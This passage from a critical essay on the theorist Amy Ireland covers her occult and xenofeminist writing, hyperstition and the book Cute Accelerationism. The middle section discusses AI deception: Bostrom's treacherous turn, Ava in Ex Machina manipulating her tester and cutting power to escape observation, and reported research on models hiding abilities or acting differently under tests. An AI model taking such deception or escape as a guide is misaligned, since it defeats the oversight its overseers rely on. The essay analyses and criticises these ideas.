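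The date is wrong. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), dated 31 August 1955, uses the term in its title and in its first sentence, which proposes a "2 month, 10 man study". The prophecy still holds, since 1955 is within seven years of 1949, but Ireland can no longer say "exactly", which was what made the coincidence eerie. She also chose the event afterwards, and Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence or a 1951 cybernetics meeting in Paris would have served just as well.

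Parsons's own papers weaken the match further, since one of his letters places Babalon's birth a decade before Dartmouth. In the *Book of Babalon*, he says that the January operation was meant to get him an "elemental mate". On 6 March 1946, he wrote to Crowley that the birth was "now accomplished" and that he did not yet know the vehicle (Parsons, 1946, *Correspondence from Jack Parsons to Aleister Crowley*).

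The texts themselves are also unreliable. According to the esotericism podcast SHWEP, Parsons never published these manuscripts, and the podcast's makers do not know where they are. Ireland's last line adapts the message from Babalon that Parsons (1946) set down in *Liber 49*. An online copy gives its date as 29 February 1946, a day that did not exist.

### Woman as zero

In Crowley's writings, Babalon makes herself everyone's servant and so becomes everyone's mistress. Ireland finds the same reversal in feminist theory. The philosopher Luce Irigaray reread Freud and concluded that he defined woman only as a man with something missing, a zero beside man's one. In this scheme, woman is the mirror in which men see themselves, and men exchange her like money. Plant accepts the description but sees an advantage in it. Someone without a fixed identity can imitate any identity, and men cannot control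 what they can't see. Machines share this position because they too are tools and go-betweens. Plant adds that zero makes all the ones possible in binary code, so it is more than an absence. Ireland gives the name "black circuit" to the alliance that women and machines form out of men's sight.

Plant has a point about written numbers, where the zero distinguishes 101 from 11. But inside a computer, 0 and 1 are labels for two electrical states, and engineers could swap the labels throughout without changing what the machine does. Neither fact supports a conclusion about women. The politics is riskier, because misogynists have long described women as seductive, unreadable and secretly plotting, and Ireland keeps that description but sides with the plotters. She calls the result a feminism "of forces, not individuals", which is hard to reconcile with the manifesto's faith in reason. Secret plotting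 also doesn't suit people campaigning for access to hormones, who have to say openly what they need.

Ireland also contrasts reproduction with replication. Reproduction is how men pass down their name and likeness through women who get no credit for the work. Replication is machines making and altering other machines, with no father involved. Her use of "replication" is a little confusing, because the word normally means exact copying, whereas she expects each new machine to differ from the last.

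### The Turing test and two films

A machine passes the Turing test if it convinces a human judge that it is human. Ireland replaces "convinces" with "deceives". Turing had noted that a machine would give itself away by being too good at arithmetic, so it has to be intelligent enough to hide its ability. Ireland says that by the time the deception is revealed, it will be too late. She does not mention that Turing introduced his test through a parlour game in which a man tries to pass as a woman, though this would have suited her argument.

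A program can mislead a judge without having a plan of its own if its designers made it pause before answering sums. A machine that hides its ability now in order to escape later does have a plan, but passing the test would not show that it had one.

Ireland takes the plan from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts against its makers once it is strong enough. He adds that an AI might let its makers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with the same goals and to trust the successor more.

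She sees a perfect example in Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2015). Nathan, the head of a technology company, brings a young employee named Caleb to his compound to test Ava, a robot with a woman's face. Ava reads Caleb's expressions, works out what he desires, and causes power cuts so they can talk without Nathan watching. Caleb falls for Ava and helps with the escape. Kyoko, an earlier robot that Nathan uses for housework and sex, stabs him, and Ava locks Caleb in and leaves. Ireland calls Ava "it" and says most of the film's critics repeated Caleb's mistake of falling for the human mask.

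Gabe Ibáñez's *Automata* (2014) takes place in 2044 on an irradiated earth, where a protocol prevents robots from modifying themselves. A technician removes this limit from Cleo, a sex robot. The technician explains that the evolution from an ape's brain to a human one took about seven million years, and that an unrestricted robot made the same advance in weeks. Cleo then builds a successor that no human could design and heads into the wasteland.

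The idea of replication fits *Automata* well but not *Ex Machina*, where Ava builds nothing. Ireland emphasizes the alliance between Ava and Kyoko, but Nathan destroys Kyoko and Ava leaves without her. Bostrom's idea of an AI that accepts its own end could explain Kyoko's role, but only if she and Ava share a goal, which the film never establishes.

Ireland's use of Bostrom also conflicts with one of her own footnotes to "The Poememenon". Bostrom holds the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Ireland argues in the footnote that runaway feedback undermines this thesis, because it abolishes the separation of "is" from "ought" on which she thinks the thesis depends. Nobody can then know in advance how a self-redesigning intelligence will develop. But an AI that waits for years to betray its makers has to keep the same goal throughout,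 and one that rewrites its aims as it grows may lose the goal that gave it a reason to pretend.

Ava deceives Caleb because Garland wrote the script that way. Ireland defends her use of fiction by arguing that we could know this kind of threat directly only when it was too late. The films do usefully illustrate that the human judge is part of any such test and may be its weakest part, but they don't show how often real systems would exploit this.

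By 2026 there was better evidence than films that Ireland was right that capable machines might hide their abilities. Researchers had reported AI models that did worse than they could on certain tasks without revealing it, and models that behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test. But she was too pessimistic about detecting this, because the researchers caught these cases in time, although nobody knows how many others they missed.

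### Forecast or hyperstition

Ireland offers a reply to most of these objections near the end of "The Poememenon". She writes that drawing a diagram does more than describe something that already exists, and that "'Teleoplexy' is hyperstition." In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, anyone who wants to call up a demon must learn its name. In Ireland's version, they must invent it. On this reading, Land's new word and Parsons's prophecy succeed if people repeat them and act on them. They are not reports, so a document from 1955 cannot refute them. McKenzie Wark takes another non-literal approach in Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, reading Land "for the symptoms of the age", and one could read Ireland's essays that way too.

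This is the best defence open to her, but it leaves the essays with no value as evidence. A defence that makes it impossible for her to be wrong about Dartmouth also makes it impossible for her to be right about capital, and someone who wants to know whether AI will escape human control learns only that the idea is exciting. Martel, in a University of Chicago dissertation, calls the theory of hyperstition "underdeveloped", and that is evident here. Ireland says that once someone has summoned the demon, making it real is only a matter of how efficiently the idea spreads, but plenty of prophecies have spread efficiently and never come true.

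The defence also contradicts her fatalism, because if a story brings about a future by persuading people, people who aren't persuaded can help to prevent it.

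## Urbanomic, Cute Accelerationism and public lectures

According to Herder, Ireland has worked since 2021 for Urbanomic, a British press and arts organisation that promotes philosophy as a creative practice. Urbanomic holds that academic philosophers have retreated into isolation and that scientists have become too specialised for outsiders to follow. It brings both together with artists at events and in its journal, *Collapse*, which has run to eight volumes since 2006. Its catalogue includes the collected writings of Nick Land and of the Ccru, as well as books by Reza Negarestani and Peter Wolfendale, the rationalists who organised the Berlin conference where Laboria Cuboniks began. Ireland had told Schmaltz that she had no plans to choose between her two projects, and Urbanomic publishes work related to both.

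Ireland is an editor and translator at Urbanomic and has contributed to at least three of its books. She wrote the foreword to *Revolutionary Demonology* (December 2022), by the Italian collective Gruppo di Nun. Unsound's festival biography, *Maya B. Kronic & Amy Ireland*, describes that book as an "anthology of occult resistance" about the start of a "Digital Middle Ages" and the politics of magical thinking. Ireland's "Black Circuit" also touches on the occult, with a rocket scientist and his demon. She also co-wrote *Cute Accelerationism* and co-edited a collection about China.

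Urbanomic's collection *Machine Decision is Not Final* (2025) runs to 408 pages. According to NYU Shanghai's page on the book, Ireland edited it with Anna Greenspan and Bogna Konior, who teach at the university, and Benjamin Bratton, who used to teach there. The editors argue that nobody can understand machine intelligence from one part of the world alone, and they don't try to extract a single "Chinese" philosophy of artificial intelligence. They start from the difficulty of translating the Chinese term for it, *rengong zhineng*. The first part of the book takes its title from *rengong* ("humanmade") and the last from *zhineng* ("intelligence"). In between, contributors write about the history of Chinese cybernetics, data centres in Guizhou and a Chinese rover on Mars. Ireland's chapter, "Chive City", is the last before Bratton's afterword. The editors' argument is a fair criticism of her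 2017 essay on machines, which took nearly all its evidence from English-language films, theory and occultism.

She has also written for art magazines. *Spike* credits her with an essay on cryptocurrency and patriarchy in issue 70 (2021–22), which was about plans to rebuild the internet around blockchains. The bookshop Printed Matter's listing for the issue advertises a "feminist case for crypto", which is presumably hers.

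### From a short commission to a book

In 2020 the website Minority Report asked Ireland and Maya B. Kronic for a short text on cuteness. Kronic is Urbanomic's head of research and development, a former member of the Ccru, and an editor of both Land's collected writings and the standard accelerationist reader. The two kept missing the deadline. According to readthis.wtf's *Cute Circuitries Interview (with Amy Ireland)*, Ireland wrote that the piece had "grown into a total beast" and that they were beginning to doubt how much control they had over it. The text became Ireland and Kronic's *Cute Accelerationism* (2024), a 232-page book hardly bigger than a passport.

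*Cute Accelerationism* is also a love story about its authors, who treat falling in love as their best example of acceleration. In Iadarola's interview for *Spike*, *Is Accelerationism the Same Thing As Falling in Love?*, Ireland explained that love catches people off guard, makes them silly and may wreck the life they had, and that they can either go along with it or hold back and perhaps be miserable. Kronic also wanted to describe gender transition starting from euphoria, because existing accounts seemed to them to hide a moral or a fixed identity.

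### Cuteness as a process

Ireland and Kronic think of cuteness as a process, while most people think of it as a property of a thing, like its size. Their publisher describes cute objects as "just spinoffs" of this process.

The process begins with biology, as adults find big eyes and round faces hard to resist, which helps babies survive. But an exaggerated copy can work better than the real thing. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that oystercatchers given a giant artificial egg tried to sit on it instead of their own. Ireland and Kronic draw on his work, according to Xenogothic's *Cute/Acc's Postmodern Princedoms*, a blog essay of February 2024. A cartoonist can draw eyes larger than any baby's, and a company can print them on a key chain. The buyer then feels tenderness towards the key chain, so the impulse to nurture no longer has much to do with raising children. Ireland, who had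 looked to machines for a way out of the family in "Black Circuit", here finds one in cute products such as Hello Kitty.

This explains only why cute things sell. Cuteness becomes a feedback loop once its admirers start to change themselves. Kronic says in Yalcinkaya's *How cute became the defining aesthetic of the internet age* (2024) that it is "quite hard to appreciate cute without eventually wanting to become cute". People copy a drawn face with make-up or a filter, then post a photograph of the result, which other people copy. Ireland describes cuteness as a loop between fiction and reality that eventually dissolves the difference between them. This is another example of hyperstition, and it improves on the Ccru's story about cyberspace because anyone can watch the intermediate steps on a phone.

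Ireland and Kronic also draw on the history of the word "cute", which began as a short form of "acute" and once meant sharp or cunning. They suggest that the older meaning is still there but hidden, so something cute may be cleverer than it looks. In Ireland's 2017 reading of *Ex Machina*, Ava has the same advantage. But etymology can't show that cute things are cunning, just as it can't show that nice people are secretly foolish because "nice" once meant foolish.

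### The self as a database

Japanese fans use the word *moé* for the affection they feel for fictional characters. The critic Hiroki Azuma, another Urbanomic author, argued that these fans respond less to a character's story than to a set of appealing traits, such as cat ears or a maid's uniform. Artists take these traits from a common stock, which he compared to a database, and recombine them. Ireland thinks people now put themselves together this way. She told Yalcinkaya that instead of producing themselves as a man or a woman, people pick "little bits and pieces" and rearrange them until the combination fits.

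Ten traits that a person can either adopt or not allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, where the old scheme allowed two. Some of the traits come from animals and machines. The result is close to the "gender abolition" of the *Xenofeminist Manifesto*, which was also meant to increase variety.

Ireland goes further when she tells Iadarola that selfhood explodes into these fragments and that interiority empties out "until there's nothing but surface". Her own description doesn't support this. Somebody has to pick the pieces and judge when they fit "your identity and your body", as she put it to Yalcinkaya. A boy who tries on cat ears and decides that they suit him may well have discovered something about himself. He still has a self, just as Ireland was still the author of *Bouequet* after she gave up control over how people read it.

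### Dollification

The first chapter of *Cute Accelerationism* contains several very short definitions of accelerationism. In the one Kronic quoted to *Spike*, people "submit to the future early enough" to help make it "too late to turn back". By this definition, wanting a future and putting oneself at its mercy help to bring it about.

Ireland's example of dollification, in which people make themselves look like dolls through means such as cosmetic surgery, make-up tutorials and nail art, can show how this might work. A phone filter enlarges the eyes and smooths the skin. A few users prefer the filtered face to their own and copy it with make-up, and some go to a surgeon. They take a risk, because at first they look odd. Then their pictures attract attention, more people copy them, and the companies that make filters and cosmetics follow the demand. After a while the altered face looks ordinary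 and an unaltered one looks tired. The people who submitted early have helped create the standard they seemed only to be obeying.

This is a plausible description of how a norm spreads, but "too late to turn back" is its weak point. A person may not be able to undo surgery, but societies often give up beauty standards. Thick eyebrows, for example, came back into fashion after women plucked theirs thin in the 1990s. Fashion often moves more like Yeats's gyres than like a runaway process. It also matters who sets the standard. Women have long been asked to look like dolls, and Yalcinkaya points out that social media companies make money from everything their users post, and that looking cuter makes a user easier to sell.

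Ireland's examples include "DIY endocrine experimentation", which means people managing their own hormones. The *Xenofeminist Manifesto* has the same example, but presents it as a way for people to take control of their bodies from doctors and officials. Here Ireland presents it as part of a future that is "turning us into cute objects". One person taking one pill could fit either description, but the manifesto's is more useful because it leads to questions about who makes the drugs and who can get them.

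Kronic prefers examples from music. In the 1990s the Ccru listened to jungle and heard the future in it. The music was so fast and heavily processed that Kronic couldn't tell whether humans or machines were playing. Twenty years later the producer SOPHIE and the artists of the label PC Music used digital tools to stretch and squash sound just as thoroughly, but the result was bright, bouncy and often silly. Xenogothic singles out "Hey QT" (2014), a pop song that doubles as a jingle for an elusive energy drink. Kronic thinks critics miss what is new in such music when they classify it as consumerism. Kronic follows Deleuze and Guattari in holding that capitalism releases new sensations, even though it then packages and sells them.

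### The race to be darkest

Ireland and Kronic aimed the book partly at other accelerationists. Ireland told Iadarola that around 2017 a "micro-war" broke out online between unconditional, right-wing, gender and other accelerationists and turned into a race to be "darker and more hardcore than everyone else". People scored points by claiming to be in closer touch with reality than their rivals. Kronic describes the typical vision of the time as macho, with everyone preparing to be hard and cold enough to side with the robots of the *Terminator* films. Ireland and Kronic prefer the answer that Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, gave on Reddit in 2014, when he named kittens as something he had never imagined people would use the internet for.

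Ireland placed "The Poememenon" within unconditional accelerationism that same year, and in "Black Circuit" she made a demon the hidden parent of artificial intelligence. Xenogothic affectionately calls her a "crypt-mother" of the scene. In March 2019 a white supremacist murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, and his manifesto used the word "accelerationism" for the strategy of provoking a race war. Xenogothic recalls that theoretical discussion online seemed to stop after the attack. The first posts about cute accelerationism appeared late that year.

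Ireland and Kronic diagnose the earlier mood as well as offering an alternative to it. They ask in the book, "Was all that dark posturing just another way of stopping things from happening?" The question is shrewd, because someone who boasts that he can face the worst is still protecting an image of himself, so by accelerationism's own standard he hasn't let go of much. But a cheerful mood is no better as evidence about the future than a grim one.

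Ireland's theory has changed less than its mood. She told Iadarola that accelerationists do more than predict "Ray Kurzweil's singularity or some shit like that". Kurzweil, an American inventor, predicts that machine intelligence will soon outgrow human intelligence and transform the species. Ireland proposed anastrophe instead, much as she had in 2017, with people's role being to let the future work through them.

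Love illustrates this better than anything in the 2017 essays. Two people who act as if they have a future together often end up with one because they acted that way, without any signal travelling back in time. But the comparison also counts against the book's argument, because plenty of people fall in love without building a future together, and others decide against it. Ireland presents the lover as facing a choice, whereas the book says "there is no freedom or exit from the process", only more or less successful ways of going through it.

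### Effective accelerationism

By the time the book came out, many more people had heard of a different accelerationism. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a Silicon Valley movement for developing AI as fast as possible. According to *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, the movement's supporters think unrestricted progress in AI will solve humanity's problems and that stagnation is more dangerous than losing control. They regard people who want slow and careful development as "doomers". In *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025), the critic Benjamin Noys, who coined the term "accelerationism" in its current sense, describes the movement's aim as spreading consciousness, or whatever replaces it, throughout the universe.

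Both movements draw on Land and oppose attempts to slow down, but they have little else in common. Effective accelerationists have a goal and a policy, which is to keep regulators away from the people building AI. Ireland and Kronic have neither, and they don't think founders or anyone else is in control. They look for the future in bedrooms and fan cultures rather than data centres. This makes *Cute Accelerationism* the more original of the two, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a company should train a more powerful model. A reader who surrenders to the future in general has no reason to resist the particular future that effective accelerationists are lobbying for.

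Noys doesn't discuss Ireland's book, but one of his general objections applies to it. He argues that accelerationists merely inverted the left's fear of technology, and that they treat technology as a mythic force rather than a social reality that somebody owns and controls. Ireland tells Iadarola that we are tumbling "inexorably toward the great asymptotic kitten outside history". She is joking, but the image can still make technology seem like a mythic force, and it distracts from the companies that own the filters.

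### Reviews and objections

The book's publicity quotes praise from McKenzie Wark and Parker Mumford. Wark, writing in *Frieze*, admires Ireland and Kronic for finding "not just a pattern but a project" in the debris of recent media culture, and says the book is itself cute. Mumford, of *The Provincetown Independent*, says it challenged everything he thought he knew about human nature.

Xenogothic, who had defended Laboria Cuboniks against their critics in 2019, is just as enthusiastic. The essay presents the book as a return to what accelerationists originally wanted, which was to find out what kinds of people capitalism produces but cannot contain, and to have fun doing it. It criticises a rival "cute/acc" associated with Milady, a project that sold cartoon avatars as digital collectibles. Milady's manifesto declares that the time of theories is over, and Xenogothic objects that this turns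 childlike openness into anti-intellectualism. The manifesto also states that no thermodynamic equation explains why Hello Kitty is cute. Xenogothic insists that there is a thermodynamics of Hello Kitty, because a few lines are enough to make the character instantly recognisable. This is a good observation about drawing, but Milady is right that no thermodynamic equation explains the character's cuteness.

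A less friendly response comes from Neon Vagabond's *Thoughts on Alexander Avila's Patreon-exclusive guide to accelerationismn*. The blogger, who likes the older, darker style, complains that the book tries to scrub out the influence of Land and the Ccru, and finds this strange. The blogger wrongly describes Ireland as a member of the Ccru, and the charge of concealment is hard to sustain when one of the book's authors is an editor of Land's collected writings. The authors also begin by saying that Cute lured them with "a different meltdown", which anyone who knows Land's essay "Meltdown" will recognise. Newcomers will miss the reference, however, and they are the readers who most need to know where the idea of surrendering to the future came from.

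Neon Vagabond also thinks that the darkness was useful because it let people admit that the coming future was frightening and stay interested in it anyway. In this view, accelerationism without it risks becoming a sweetened version of some more familiar politics. The authors' question about dark posturing only partly answers this, because it deals with people who were showing off but not with those who were frightened for good reasons.

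In *On Cutewashing* (Lamerichs, 2026), the media scholar Nicolle Lamerichs offers a simpler explanation of the boom in cuteness, which she describes as "affective consumption", a feeling that shops sell. People can do little about housing costs, inflation or the climate, but they can afford a Hello Kitty key chain, and it cheers them up. Kronic partly agrees, having told Yalcinkaya that "we live in un-cute times". Ireland and Kronic would presumably reply to Lamerichs, as they do about pop music, that a thing can be for sale and still be new. They can both be right, since Lamerichs explains why someone buys a third key chain, while Ireland and Kronic better explain why someone starts wearing the ears. But comfort shopping would account for much of the boom even if no acceleration were happening, so the boom is poor evidence for it.

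### Lectures and festivals

Ireland has presented her work to live audiences for years, at first often remotely. Xenogothic recalls that in 2017 she was projected from Australia onto the walls of a basement room in London's Deptford Town Hall, and called Negarestani's *Cyclonopedia* the greatest love story ever told.

Since the book appeared, she and Kronic have usually performed together. On 5 December 2024 they gave a free audiovisual performance at the Cukrarna gallery in Ljubljana. Cukrarna's *Maya B. Kronic & Amy Ireland* lists the "symptomatology, aetiology, epidemiology" of Cute among the performance's subjects, treating Cute as a disease that the speakers had caught. The co-producers included a conference on the legacy of antihumanism, the position Ireland had defended against Keston Sutherland. The archive of Unsound, the experimental music festival in Kraków, also lists the pair.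 The entry probably dates from 2025, since it describes *Sonic Faction*, published in September 2024, as a book from the previous year.

On 12 March 2026 Ireland and Kronic lectured at Goldsmiths in London, as part of the Department of Visual Cultures' public programme. Goldsmiths' *Cute Accelerationism* lists Simon O'Sullivan as the moderator. He was an apt choice, because he had complained that the rationalist accelerationists left out feeling. In a review that Xenogothic quotes, he also argued that capitalism shapes people's moods and desires as well as their ideas, so new ideas alone could not get anyone beyond it. The feelings he listed there were anxiety, resentment, depression and fear, whereas Ireland and Kronic came to talk about joy.
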